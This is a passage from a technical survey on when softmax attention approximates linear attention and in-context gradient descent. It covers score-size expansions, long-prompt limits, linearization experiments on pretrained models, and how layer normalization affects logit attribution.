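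With scores $(2, 0, -2)$ the weights are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, while the linear approximation gives 1, 0.333 and $-0.333$. The largest error is 0.35, mainly because a softmax weight can't be negative. The second-order formula also fails for scores this large, giving an error of $+0.22$ on the first token when the true error is $-0.13$.

As the scores shrink, the query-dependent part of the output shrinks too, but the offset stays the same size. In the first example, the offset weight is ten times the largest query-dependent term. To produce a full-sized update, a layer has to amplify its output, which also amplifies the offset.

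### One head against two

A second head can remove the offset. Suppose that one head has scores $s_i$, that another has scores $-s_i$, and that the layer subtracts the second head's output from the first. If both heads use the same values, the combined weight of token $i$ is

$$a_i(s) - a_i(-s) = \frac{2}{N}(s_i - \bar s) + \text{terms of third order and higher}.$$

The offset cancels, and so does the whole second-order error, because squares don't change when the scores change sign. For the scores $(0.1, 0, -0.1)$, the pair of heads gives the first token a weight of 0.06656, and the linear formula gives 0.06667. The error falls from about 3% of the informative part to under 0.2%. For $(2, 0, -2)$ it's still 36%, so the scores need to be small even with a second head. The second head also doesn't undo the centring of the inputs.

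Von Oswald and colleagues tested this in an appendix by putting the softmax back into their regression models. A single layer with one softmax head failed to match one gradient step, and tuning the learning rate and initialization made no significant difference. With two heads, the loss fell a lot and the layer's predictions aligned much better with gradient descent, but the loss stayed slightly above that of a gradient step.

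The trained weights fit the explanation. Von Oswald and colleagues scaled each head's query-key matrix by that head's output factor and found that the off-diagonal entries of the two scaled matrices were almost exact opposites, so the sum of the matrices was close to diagonal, as the construction requires.

He et al. show the cancellation of the offset more directly. They trained one-layer softmax models from random starting weights on prompts of 40 examples with five-dimensional Gaussian inputs. In every trained head, the query-key matrix was close to a number $\omega$ times the identity matrix, and the output was the weighted average of the labels times another number $\mu$. The two-head model learned $\omega \approx 0.13$ and $\mu \approx 3.5$ in one head, and the same numbers with negative signs in the other. Since the two values of $\mu$ add to zero, the mean label cancels.

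What remains is approximately one gradient step on centred inputs. The theory of He and colleagues predicts a learning rate near $1/(1 + (1+\sigma^2)d/N)$, where $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ is the variance of the label noise and $d = 5$ is now the input dimension. This gives 0.88, compared with $2 \cdot 3.5 \cdot 0.13 = 0.91$ from the trained weights. A four-head model learned the same predictor, with one positive head, two negative heads sharing the other role, and one head that did almost nothing.

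The single-head model learned much larger scores, with $\omega \approx 0.52$ and $\mu \approx 1.42$. An approximate formula that He and colleagues derive for the training loss explains why. For one head it is

$$1 + \sigma^2 - 2\mu\omega + \mu^2\left(\omega^2 + \frac{1+\sigma^2}{N}\, e^{d\omega^2}\right).$$

The last term is noise. If $\omega$ is tiny, the head needs a large $\mu$ to produce a useful prediction, but a large $\mu$ also multiplies the mean label, which is mostly noise. If $\omega$ is large, the exponential is no longer close to linear. Minimizing over $\mu$ and then over $\omega$ gives $\omega = 1/\sqrt d$, or 0.45 here. A query of typical length $\sqrt d$ then has scores with a standard deviation of 1, well outside the small-score regime. An opposite pair has no offset to amplify, so in theory its scores should shrink toward zero. In practice they stop at a small value that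 depends on details such as the learning rate.

So training can lead a softmax layer with at least two heads into the near-linear regime, at least on regression prompts with Gaussian inputs, where a linear method works well. He et al. report that their multi-head models matched the error of a gradient step, a closer match than von Oswald et al. obtained. Von Oswald et al. used only 10 examples in 10 dimensions, where subtracting the sample mean loses a larger share of the data, and this may explain part of the difference.

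### Long prompts with Gaussian tokens

The second route doesn't require small scores. Suppose that the tokens are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $G$. As the prompt gets longer, the softmax output for a query token $z$ approaches

$$W_V m + W_V\, G\, W_K^\top W_Q\, z .$$

This is exactly linear in $z$ apart from the constant term. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2026) gives a short proof.

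1. With infinitely many tokens, the softmax output is the average value under a new distribution, which is the token distribution reweighted by the exponential of the score.
2. A Gaussian density is the exponential of a quadratic function of the token. The score is linear in the token, so multiplying the two adds a linear term to the exponent.
3. Completing the square shows that the result is another Gaussian with the same covariance, whose mean has moved from $m$ to $m + G\, W_K^\top W_Q z$.
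4. Multiplying this mean by $W_V$ gives the output.

In one dimension, with standard normal tokens and scores $u z z'$ for token $z'$, the softmax reweighting shifts the normal distribution by $uz$ without changing its shape, so the output is $uz$.

For tokens centred on zero, this is also the limit of linear attention with a factor of $1/N$. If $m$ isn't zero, the two limits differ by $\bar v - \bar s\,\bar v$, as in the small-score expansion. Regression prompts with centred Gaussian inputs meet the condition, because within one prompt the label is a linear function of the input, plus Gaussian noise in some setups, so the whole token $(x, y)$ is Gaussian. With infinitely many examples, a single softmax head can therefore take an exact gradient step. The mean label averages out in this limit, whereas at 40 examples it kept the single head of He and colleagues away from small scores.

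Other token distributions give other answers. Let the tokens be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1, as for standard normal tokens, and linear attention again gives $uz$. Softmax attention gives

$$\frac{e^{uz} - e^{-uz}}{e^{uz} + e^{-uz}} = \tanh(uz).$$

At $uz = 0.1$ this is 0.0997, close to the linear value of 0.1. At $uz = 2$ it is 0.96 instead of 2, and a longer prompt doesn't bring it closer.

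A series expansion puts both routes into one formula. If $t$ is the number that multiplies each one-dimensional token to give its score, the infinite-prompt output is the derivative of $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{tz'}]$ with respect to $t$, which expands to

$$\kappa_1 + \kappa_2 t + \frac{\kappa_3}{2} t^2 + \frac{\kappa_4}{6} t^3 + \dots$$

The coefficients are the *cumulants* of the token distribution. $\kappa_1$ is the mean, $\kappa_2$ is the variance, and the later ones describe features such as skewness and heavy tails. For small $t$, only the first two terms matter, whatever the distribution. For large $t$, the output stays linear only if all later cumulants are zero, which is true only of Gaussian and constant distributions.

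Clusters are a common way for real data to be non-Gaussian. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, work out the infinite-prompt limit for tokens that come from several Gaussian clusters. With two equally common clusters centred at $m$ and $-m$, each with covariance $G$, it is

$$W_V\, G\, W_K^\top W_Q z + W_V m \tanh(m^\top W_K^\top W_Q z).$$

The first term is the linear map from before. The second term selects a cluster, because it approaches $W_V m$ or $-W_V m$ as the query aligns more strongly with one cluster or the other. Linear attention always mixes the clusters in fixed proportions.

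Whether a trained layer uses this second term depends on the task, so clustered tokens allow a large deviation but don't guarantee one. Gabet and colleagues show that a head can make the nonlinear term vanish or stay constant when the task is to classify points from two such clusters, where the best decision rule is linear. Removing noise from the points requires the selection. Two softmax heads reproduce the optimal denoiser exactly, but linear attention can't come close to that denoiser's error with any number of heads.

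*In-Context Convergence of Transformers* (Huang, Cheng and Liang, 2023) studies regression prompts whose inputs come from a fixed set of $K$ perpendicular unit vectors. It proves that, for long prompts, gradient descent drives a one-layer softmax model toward large scores, until a query puts nearly all its attention on the examples with exactly the same input. This is the opposite of the small-score regime.

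Even so, the outputs can look linear, because a linear attention layer with a suitable scale also predicts the correct label for each of the $K$ inputs if they are all equally common. Doubling the query vector doubles the linear output but hardly changes the softmax output, a difference that a test restricted to the training inputs would miss.

### How long the prompt must be

Real prompts are finite, so the limit is only useful with a bound on the distance to it. Boursier and Boyer assume that the tokens are independent draws from a distribution centred on zero whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with scale $\sigma \geq 1$ (a *sub-Gaussian* distribution). The query is a fresh draw from a similar distribution with scale 1. Averaged over prompts and queries, the squared distance between the finite-prompt and infinite-prompt outputs is then at most

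$$c_1 \sigma^6\, \frac{\ln N}{N^{c_2/\sigma^2}},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and on the layer's weights. Similar bounds hold for the gradients that training uses.

The exponent $c_2/\sigma^2$ can be small. If it were 0.1, halving the squared error would require a prompt roughly a thousand times longer, ignoring the logarithm. The bound covers only the distance to the limit. That limit is linear for Gaussian tokens, but the assumptions also allow many distributions for which it is not linear, including that of the $\pm 1$ tokens.

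For a single fixed query, the squared error in the analysis of Boursier and Boyer falls as $1/N$, but the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the square of the score size. A simple count shows where this sensitivity comes from. The *effective number of tokens*, $1/\sum_i a_i^2$, is $N$ if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single token has all the weight. Suppose the scores are Gaussian with standard deviation $\tau$. In a long prompt the sum of the exponentials is close to $N e^{\tau^2/2}$, and the sum of their squares is close to $N e^{2\tau^2}$. The effective number is therefore about

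$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{(N e^{\tau^2/2})^2}{N e^{2\tau^2}} = N e^{-\tau^2}.$$

The reweighted bell curve is centered $\tau$ standard deviations away from the bulk of the tokens, so the average depends on the few tokens that far out. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is typically about 3.2, so with $\tau = 3$ the head's average would have to land near the most extreme token in a 1,000-token prompt, which it can't do reliably.

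The table also gives the size of the nonlinear part of the weights relative to the linear part. For Gaussian scores in a long prompt, this ratio is $\sqrt{e^{\tau^2} - 1 - \tau^2}\,/\,\tau$.

| Standard deviation of scores, $\tau$ | Nonlinear part of weights, relative to linear part | Effective number out of 1,000 tokens | Prompt length for 100 effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 990 | 101 |
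| 0.3 | 22% | 914 | 109 |
| 1 | 85% | 368 | 272 |
| 2 | 350% | 18 | 5,460 |
| 3 | 3,000% | below 1 (formula no longer valid) | 810,000 |

The second column shows that the weights can be very nonlinear while the output is almost linear. At $\tau = 1$ the nonlinear part of the weights is nearly as large as the linear part, but for Gaussian tokens it is uncorrelated with the values and averages out over a long prompt. For non-Gaussian tokens it may be correlated with the values, and over a short prompt it doesn't average out enough.

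These formulas also apply roughly to the trained models of He and colleagues. For a typical query, the single-head model has $\tau \approx 1.16$, which leaves about 10 effective examples out of 40 and makes the nonlinear part of the weights about as large as the linear part. Each head of the two-head model has $\tau \approx 0.29$ and about 37 effective examples. The two heads' second-order errors cancel, so the nonlinear part of their combined weights is only about 3% of the linear part.

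Boursier and Boyer tested their predictions on the same kind of task, with five-dimensional Gaussian inputs and noisy labels. They first gave softmax attention and linear attention (with the factor $1/N$) identical random weights. The outputs and gradients of the two layers grew closer as the prompt got longer. They also trained both layers from the same starting weights on the same data, at prompt lengths including 10, 100 and 1,000. The longer the prompt, the closer the two sets of weights stayed during training. Linear attention reached a lower error at every length, but the gap narrowed as the prompt got longer, and both appeared to approach the limit set by the label noise.

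Correlated inputs gave similar results, though the error approached its limit more slowly and the weights followed more erratic paths. These tests support the theory where its assumptions hold, but they used single layers with Gaussian inputs, which is about the most favourable case for it.

Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025), in *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, obtain sharper rates for a less demanding quantity. They bound the error in averages over all of a layer's outputs, such as the mean output, instead of the error for each query. They also let the queries come from the same tokens as the keys and values, as in an ordinary self-attention layer. The rate depends on what they call the *attention horizon*,

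$$H = \lVert G^{1/2} W_K^\top W_Q\, G^{1/2} \rVert ,$$

where the bars denote the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. $H$ is the largest standard deviation that the scores can have for a query one standard deviation from the mean.

For sub-Gaussian tokens, the error is at most of order $N^{-\beta}$ with $\beta = 1/(2(1 + 32H^2))$, up to logarithmic factors. The predicted exponent for Gaussian tokens is $\beta = 1/(2(1+H^2))$. In simulations with four-dimensional Gaussian tokens, the measured exponents agreed well with this prediction over a wide range of $H$.

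When $H$ is close to 0, the exponent is 0.5, the usual rate for averages, so a prompt four times as long halves the error. For Gaussian tokens, the exponent falls to 0.25 at $H = 1$, where halving the error takes 16 times as many tokens. At $H = 2$, halving it takes about a thousand times as many. The general guarantee is much weaker, with an exponent of 0.015 at $H = 1$. As $H$ grows without limit, the softmax picks the token with the highest score, and for one-dimensional Gaussian tokens the error in the mean output then falls only as $1/\sqrt{\ln N}$.

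### What to record in a trained model

The first measurement is the variance of the scores for each head and each query, over the positions that the query can attend to. Pooling scores across queries would add differences between the queries' means, which don't affect the softmax output. The measurements also need to include the upper end of the distribution of variances, not just the average over queries, because the effective number of tokens depends exponentially on $\tau^2$ and a few queries with widely spread scores can account for most of the error. In a language model that reads from left to right, $N$ also varies with position, so long-prompt arguments don't apply to the first few positions, however long the full prompt is.

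Attention entropy, $-\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$, is a useful cross-check. It equals $\ln N$ for uniform weights and is close to $\ln N - \tau^2/2$ for Gaussian scores in a long prompt. The second formula also holds approximately for small scores of any distribution. If the measured entropy differs from the value this formula gives for the measured variance, the scores are far from Gaussian or the prompt is too short.

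A head can have high entropy without being near-linear. Suppose one of 1,000 tokens takes half the attention and the other 999 share the rest equally. The entropy is 4.1, the same as for 63 equally weighted tokens, but the effective number of tokens is only 4. Recording both numbers makes such cases detectable.

The token distribution matters whenever the scores aren't small. Histograms of the scores can reveal clusters or heavy tails. Multiplying the query vector by $\tfrac12$ and by 2 tests linearity more directly. The scaling is applied after the layer has computed the query, so that layer normalization can't undo it. If the head is linear in its query, the output minus the mean value $\bar v$ halves and doubles too. With the $\pm 1$ tokens and $uz = 1$, doubling the query would raise the output only from 0.76 to 0.96. The test needs no retraining, unlike experiments that build or convert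 a model without softmax. It checks linearity only along one direction and doesn't show whether the linear map is a gradient step.

Bohbot and colleagues computed attention horizons for the layers of BigBird-RoBERTa-base, a pretrained text encoder with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, on Wikipedia articles in three languages and on news text. They then measured how fast the mean and covariance of the attention outputs approached their values for a very large set of tokens as the number of tokens $N$ grew. Convergence was slower than the usual $N^{-1/2}$, and it slowed further as the horizon increased. Convergence was also slower than usual in BERT. It remained slower when they sampled most of the tokens from a window around the query, which is more like real text than independent draws.

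These results suggest that the scores in many heads of these two models are spread too widely for the small-score expansion to be accurate. They don't show whether the heads are linear, because the reference was a large set of tokens from real text, and the limit on real text may itself be nonlinear. How quickly a head converges to that limit doesn't determine whether the limit is linear.

In a last experiment, Bohbot and colleagues fine-tuned BigBird to sort scientific papers into 11 categories and then let each query attend to only $N$ randomly chosen tokens. With about a quarter of the tokens, accuracy was 84.5%, against 86.4% for full attention, and roughly doubling the number added only 0.7 points. The rate of disagreement with the full model's predictions fell as $N^{-0.46}$, faster than the root-mean-square error, which fell as $N^{-0.27}$. Measuring only accuracy would therefore understate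 the deviation.

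## Replacing softmax with linear attention

A more direct approach than measuring scores is to replace softmax with linear attention and see what changes. Researchers do this in three ways. Some replace the softmax in a trained model without changing any weights. Others also train the new layers to reproduce the old layers' outputs. A third group trains two models from scratch, one with softmax and one with linear attention.

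The frozen swap measures how much the existing weights rely on the softmax. It tends to overstate the softmax's role, because the later layers receive inputs unlike those they received in training. The other two procedures measure how well a model can perform without softmax. They may understate its role, because training can produce a different solution to the same task.

In most of this work, "linear attention" also has a broader meaning than it does in the identity. The weight between two positions is usually $\phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)$, where the *feature map* $\phi$ is a fixed or trained function, and many versions divide the weights by their sum. With $\phi(x) = x$ and no division, this is the linear attention in the identity. With any other $\phi$ and no division, the layer gives a gradient step on a model that is linear in $\phi(x)$ instead of $x$. *Feature-map attention* is a better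 name for these layers.

### Swapping the softmax out of a frozen model

*Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski, 2026) tests linear weights in six pretrained language models without changing any parameters. For each query, it divides the range between the lowest and highest scores into equal intervals, numbers them from the bottom up, and gives each token a weight proportional to its interval's number. As a control, it uses the same intervals with exponential weights.

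In Qwen2.5-1.5B with 32 intervals, the control raised the loss on Wikipedia text by only 0.01 nats, so the rounding did little harm. The linear weights raised it by about 8.3 nats, which multiplies the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by roughly 4,000. With 16 intervals, the linear weights raised the loss by 4.4 to 8.9 nats across the six models.

These weights are positive and sum to one, so this still isn't the linear attention used in the identity. Raw scores would allow negative weights and outputs that can grow with prompt length, and probably wouldn't do any better.

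The linear weights fail because they spread attention too evenly. With 32 intervals and 1,000 tokens, the linear rule can't give any token more than about 3% of the attention. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, on prompts of 2,048 tokens, 0.15% of the query-token pairs account for 54% of the attention, and each of those pairs has a weight of at least 0.1. Together, these figures put the effective number of tokens (as a harmonic mean over queries) below 19.

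The model doesn't need an exact softmax, though. Keeping only the highest-scoring half of the tokens raised perplexity by 0.13%. Rounding each attention weight to a power of two times the largest weight for that query raised perplexity by less than 1% in nine of ten models.

Zhu and colleagues tested one layer at a time, leaving ordinary softmax in all the others. In the tested layer, they kept only the tokens with above-average scores and compared softmax weights with equal weights on those tokens. Equal weights made the model worse by 0.02 to 0.20 nats in each of layers 2 to 28, but by 8.17 nats in the first layer. Using equal weights in all 28 layers at once made it worse by about 8.3 nats, so changing the first layer alone produces almost all of the damage.

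The other 27 layers kept their softmax and their weights, but they failed because the first layer's output was unlike what they had received in training. They might have worked if they had been trained with a different first layer, so the 8 nats don't measure how much the first layer's softmax contributes. Swapping one layer at a time does at least separate this kind of failure from an accumulation of small errors.

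The size of the disturbance doesn't predict the loss very well either. Zhu and colleagues made attention slightly flatter or slightly sharper, so that both changes moved the attention weights by the same amount on average. In each of ten models, the two changes altered the attention output by amounts within about 7% of each other. But in Gemma-2-2B, flattening raised the loss by 0.25 nats more than sharpening did, while in Llama-3.2-1B sharpening raised it slightly more. Linear weights flatten attention severely, so the loss after a frozen swap also depends on how sensitive the model is to flattening.

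### Training with and without softmax

Training from scratch avoids giving layers unfamiliar inputs, because every layer adapts to the type of attention the model uses. The results depend heavily on the task, and on some tasks softmax hurts performance.

In *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024) trained models on sequences in which each vector is the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix, $s_{t+1} = W s_t$. $W$ changes with every prompt, as the hidden quantity does in the regression tasks. In the simplest case, $W$ is a complex number $\lambda$ of length one, so multiplying by it rotates points in the plane, and the sequence is $1, \lambda, \lambda^2$ and so on.

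The attention score between the last two tokens is then $\lambda$, so linear attention can get the next token exactly by multiplying the last token by this score. For example, if $\lambda = i$, the sequence begins $1, i, -1$, the score is $i$, and the product $i \cdot (-1) = -i$ is the correct next token. Softmax weights are positive numbers, so they can shrink a token but not rotate it by an angle that depends on the prompt. Sander and colleagues trained models with and without softmax, and with and without an MLP, on such sequences of length 10. They found that softmax was incompatible with learning this mapping.

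In another experiment, Sander and colleagues gave the model tokens that each held two consecutive vectors, the format in which a linear attention layer can take a gradient step. They compared one to six layers of linear attention with the same number of gradient steps at a tuned step size. The shallow models did about as well as gradient descent, but the deeper ones had errors orders of magnitude higher. A full transformer, with softmax and MLPs, beat gradient descent. Because they added the softmax and MLPs together, the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. But the deviation favoured the full model, so a model that far outperforms its linear counterpart may also be doing something better than the identity predicts.

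Goel, Kohli and Somvanshi (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Linear vs. Quadratic Attention Models*, compared the two kinds of attention on linear regression, with ten noiseless examples per prompt and five-dimensional Gaussian inputs. "Quadratic" attention is ordinary softmax attention, which requires computation that grows with the square of the prompt length. Their linear models used the feature map $\phi(x) = \text{ReLU}(x)^2$, which sets negative entries to zero and squares the rest, and divided the attention weights by their sum. The table gives the test error, averaged over five training runs, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1.

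| Layers | Softmax | Feature-map attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.818 ± 0.069 | 0.743 ± 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.089 ± 0.010 | 0.096 ± 0.003 |
| 6 | 0.037 ± 0.004 | 0.030 ± 0.003 |

Neither kind of attention has a clear advantage. (Goel and colleagues write that softmax is slightly ahead at one layer, but it is behind in their reported results.) The two sets of models also differed in learning rate, batch size and number of training steps. The softmax models had far more parameters, 17.6 million against 4.75 million at six layers, but this probably matters less than it seems. The difference is about 12.9 million at every depth, which is the size of GPT-2's standard table of 50,257 word embeddings at this width, and a regression task does not need that table.

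Both one-layer models did much worse than a single gradient step. For $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions, a step from zero with learning rate $\eta$ has an expected error, on the same scale, of

$$1 - 2\eta + \eta^2\left(1 + \frac{d+1}{N}\right).$$

The best learning rate reduces this to $(d+1)/(N+d+1)$, or 0.375 here. The shortfall is likely because inputs and labels occupy separate tokens, so one layer has to pair them before a later layer can use them. If so, the one-layer comparison is weak evidence about softmax.

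Goel and colleagues also tried $\phi(x) = x$, but even a six-layer model learned nothing, with an error near 1. This seems to contradict the many successful experiments with linear attention on regression. The failure probably comes from dividing by the sum of the raw scores. Raw scores can be negative, so their sum can be close to zero, which makes the output very large. The identity doesn't include this division.

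On language, the gap depends mostly on the feature map. *ReGLA* (2025) compares models trained from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The softmax transformer reached a perplexity of 18.5, compared with 28.5 for a simple ReLU feature map (a loss 0.43 nats higher) and 22.4 for a trained one. ReGLA itself, which adds gates that control how quickly the layer forgets, reached 19.0, with a loss 0.03 nats above softmax. Even the ReLU model's gap is about a twentieth of the increase in loss from the frozen swap in Qwen2.5-1.5B, although the models and weightings differ.

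Removing the softmax also removes two things at once, the exponential and the division by the sum. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) separates them in language models of about 300 million parameters. Replacing only the denominator with a vector norm gave a loss curve that closely followed the softmax model's. The exact form of the division therefore seems to matter little at that scale, and the exponential is the first place to look for the cause of a large gap in an ablation.

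As with any comparison of outputs, a small gap between two trained models doesn't show that they use the same method.

### Converting pretrained language models

Engineers convert trained models because softmax attention is expensive. It has to store the key and value of every earlier token, while feature-map attention can add them up in one matrix,

$$S_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i\, \phi(k_i)^\top ,$$

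and multiply that matrix by $\phi(q_t)$. The matrix stays the same size however long the prompt is.

A typical conversion first trains each new layer to reproduce the outputs of the softmax layer it replaces. The whole model then trains to match the original's next-token probabilities. For the layerwise stage, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, minimize

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_{\ell,t} - \hat h_{\ell,t} \rVert^2 ,$$

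averaged over texts and converted layers, where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the original's hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $\hat h_{\ell,t}$ is the converted model's. A measure of deviation would divide this error by the size of what the original attention layer adds, because raw activations share a large common part.

Early conversions replaced the attention and trained the whole model without first fitting the new layers. *The Hedgehog & the Porcupine* (2024) tested this approach by putting several linear variants into a fine-tuned BERT and training the whole model further on the same task. None of the existing feature maps fully recovered the original model's score. The paper proposes Hedgehog, which trains the feature map to match the softmax weights. LoLCATs, later in 2024, applied layerwise fitting to much larger language models.

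*Flexformer* (2026) reports a similar contrast in RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter relative of BERT. Replacing the softmax with random feature maps that approximate it without bias, then fine-tuning, severely reduced performance on several language tasks. Feature maps trained to match the original attention weights recovered nearly all of it. The two methods differ in both the feature map and the fitting, so the improvement can't be credited to the fitting alone.

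Later methods build on this first step. *Degrees of Freedom for Linear Attention* (2025) sets the number of features for each layer, and *Attention to Mamba* (2026) uses a Hedgehog layer as an intermediate stage between attention and Mamba, a recurrent architecture.

Raje and colleagues obtained some of the best results so far, converting Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B-RL. They kept softmax attention in 9 of the 36 layers and replaced the rest with Gated DeltaNet, whose memory matrix changes by

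$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top .$$

When $\alpha_t = 1$, this update is exactly one gradient step on the squared error $\frac12\lVert S k_t - v_t\rVert^2$ with learning rate $\beta_t$. The converted layers therefore perform a kind of gradient descent by design, so their behavior is not evidence that the original softmax layers did the same.

They also tested earlier conversions by other groups. In the retrieval tests, the model has to find a fact hidden in a 32,000-token prompt, either alone or among similar facts stored under other keys. The mathematics column averages several benchmarks. Each cell gives the original model's score, then the converted model's, in percent.

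| Converted model | One hidden fact | Fact among similar ones | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRWKV6-7B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 49.0 → 10.6 |
| Zebra-Llama-8B | 100 → 74 | 99 → 27 | 36.0 → 21.6 |
| HypeNet-5B | 100 → 96 | 99 → 28 | 58.5 → 6.4 |
| Qwen3-4B (Raje and colleagues) | 100 → 100 | 99 → 99.6 | 81.1 → 67.6 |
| MiMo-7B-RL (Raje and colleagues) | 100 → 100 | 92.8 → 83.8 | 77.3 → 72.2 |

Raje and colleagues had an interest in showing that the older methods fail, and the original models differ in strength, so the pattern within each row is more informative than a ranking of the rows. Earlier conversions often did well on short multiple-choice benchmarks but lost most of their ability to pick one fact out of many. The newer models recovered this ability but kept only 87% and 94% of the original models' commonsense scores, and Qwen3-4B's score on the AIME 2024 competition problems fell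 from 73.8% to 52.5%.

Recall suffers because of the fixed-size memory, which *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) calls a fundamental limitation and gives as a reason to keep some softmax layers. The simplest case, with $\phi(x) = x$ and keys of length one, shows how it happens. Looking up key $k_j$ returns

$$S k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \ne j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i .$$

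The second term is interference from everything else in memory. For random keys in $d$ dimensions, dot products are around $1/\sqrt d$, so with $N$ unrelated values of equal length, the interference is about $\sqrt{N/d}$ times as large as the target value. With $d = 128$ and $N = 32{,}000$, the ratio is about 16. A softmax over the same keys, with the scores multiplied by 20, would put more than 99.9% of its weight on the right token.

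Linear attention can handle linear regression because a gradient step needs only the sum of each error times its input, and a matrix of fixed size can hold that sum for any number of examples. The regression tasks used to test the identity are therefore some of the easiest for linear attention, and good results on them don't carry over to prompts that require looking something up.

### Reading the gap after a conversion

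The layerwise stage is the most informative about the original model, because everything outside the new layers stays frozen. Raje and colleagues report that their models produced "coherent, albeit inaccurate and unrelated" text after this stage. Matching the layers one by one was evidently not enough to reproduce the original's behaviour, even with nine softmax layers still in place.

The good benchmark scores came only after the whole model had trained on about 3 billion tokens. Some of that training covered the abilities being tested, since the prompts included synthetic retrieval tasks. On one retrieval test with several questions at once, the converted MiMo model scored 100%, while the original scored 76.2%. The converted model had learned something new, so we can't infer from its success how the original handled retrieval. The remaining softmax layers also trained, and they may now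 perform functions that other layers used to perform.

A large gap is not conclusive either. Raje and colleagues trained two copies of the same partly converted Qwen3-4B. One was trained on text it generated itself, with the original model correcting each token, and the other on fixed text. After 400 million tokens, the first scored 33.3% on AIME 2024 and the second scored 17.1%. Both copies had the same architecture, so about half of the first copy's score depended on the training method.

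Training the same linear architecture from random weights helps separate what a converted model inherits from what it learns. *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (2026), a study of image models, counts a conversion as effective only if it beats this baseline, and uses the original softmax model's score as the target. If a converted model comes close to the target but barely beats the baseline, the small remaining gap reflects what the new architecture can learn, and the old weights contributed little.

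A conversion that passes this test shows only that the new architecture, initialized from the original's weights, can match the original on the chosen tasks. It doesn't show that the original's attention was near-linear, let alone that it took gradient steps. Testing near-linearity would require a stricter version of the layerwise stage, with $\phi(x) = x$, no gates and every other weight frozen. The fitted layer would have to reproduce what the softmax layer adds to the residual stream on new prompts, including prompts that depend on recall.

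## Freezing or removing layer normalization

A transformer with linear attention would still be nonlinear, because each layer's input is a normalized copy of the residual stream. GPT-2 Small applies layer normalization 25 times, once before each of its 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs and once before the unembedding. The gradient-step identity and Elhage and colleagues' path expansion both omit layer normalization.

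The only nonlinear part of layer normalization is the division of each token's vector by a single number. With some fine-tuning, a GPT-2 model can work without this division and perform only slightly worse. But the original models did use it, so the small drop in performance doesn't show that they were close to satisfying the identities.

### The parts that fold into the weights

Layer normalization subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by $\gamma$ and adds $\beta$. In GPT-2 a matrix multiplication always comes next, whether it produces queries, keys, values, MLP activations or logits. Call its matrix $W$ and its bias $b$. Subtracting the mean is itself a matrix multiplication, by $C = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $d$ is the number of entries and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. With $D_\gamma$ for the diagonal matrix that holds $\gamma$,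 the two operations together give

$$W\,\text{LN}(h) + b = \frac{1}{\sigma(h)}\,(W D_\gamma C)\,h + (W\beta + b).$$

Both brackets contain only trained weights, so one can compute them once and store them as the next layer's matrix and bias. This step, called *folding*, leaves the model's output unchanged and reduces the normalization to division by $\sigma(h)$. RMSNorm folds in the same way, without the matrix $C$.

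The division can't be folded, because $\sigma(h)$ differs from token to token. Doubling $h$ also doubles $\sigma(h)$, so the normalized vector stays the same, whereas the output of a linear map would double. Since $\sigma(h)$ depends on everything earlier layers added to the stream, each component slightly changes the input of every later one.

### Freezing the scale

Researchers usually handle the division by freezing $\sigma$. One option is to record $\sigma$ at every position on one prompt and reuse those values while analysing that prompt, much as Elhage and colleagues do with attention weights. The output on that prompt stays exact, and errors appear only in predictions of what would happen if something changed.

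The other option is to use a single average $\bar\sigma$ for all tokens, which changes the output immediately. If a token's $\sigma$ is 10% above the average, its vector is 10% too long. Apart from the effect of $\beta$, the direction is still right, so cosine similarity would not detect this error.

Freezing the final normalization on one prompt makes the logits linear in the last residual vector $r$, which is the sum of what all the components wrote. *Direct logit attribution* (DLA) uses this to give each component a share of a token's logit. If $c$ is what the component wrote and $u$ is the folded unembedding vector for the token, then

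$$\text{DLA}(c) = \frac{u \cdot c}{\sigma(r)} .$$

The *direct effect* is the amount of the logit that disappears when one deletes $c$ from the last residual vector and normalizes again:

$$\text{DE}(c) = \frac{u \cdot r}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{u \cdot (r - c)}{\sigma(r - c)} .$$

The effect is "direct" because the later components keep the outputs they had before the deletion.

A two-dimensional example shows how much these can differ. It uses $r = (3, 4)$, a component $c = (0, 4)$, and a readout along the first axis, $u = (1, 0)$. For simplicity, the normalization only divides by the root mean square.

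1. The root mean square of $(3, 4)$ is $\sqrt{25/2} \approx 3.54$, so the logit is $3/3.54 \approx 0.85$.
2. The component writes nothing along the first axis, so its DLA is $0/3.54 = 0$.
3. Deleting the component leaves $(3, 0)$, whose root mean square is about 2.12. The logit rises to $3/2.12 \approx 1.41$.
4. The direct effect is therefore $0.85 - 1.41 \approx -0.57$.

The component lowers the logit without touching the axis that the logit depends on, simply by making the vector longer. DLA misses this because it keeps $\sigma$ at 3.54. In general, the two quantities differ by

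$$\text{DE}(c) - \text{DLA}(c) = u \cdot (r - c)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{1}{\sigma(r - c)}\right),$$

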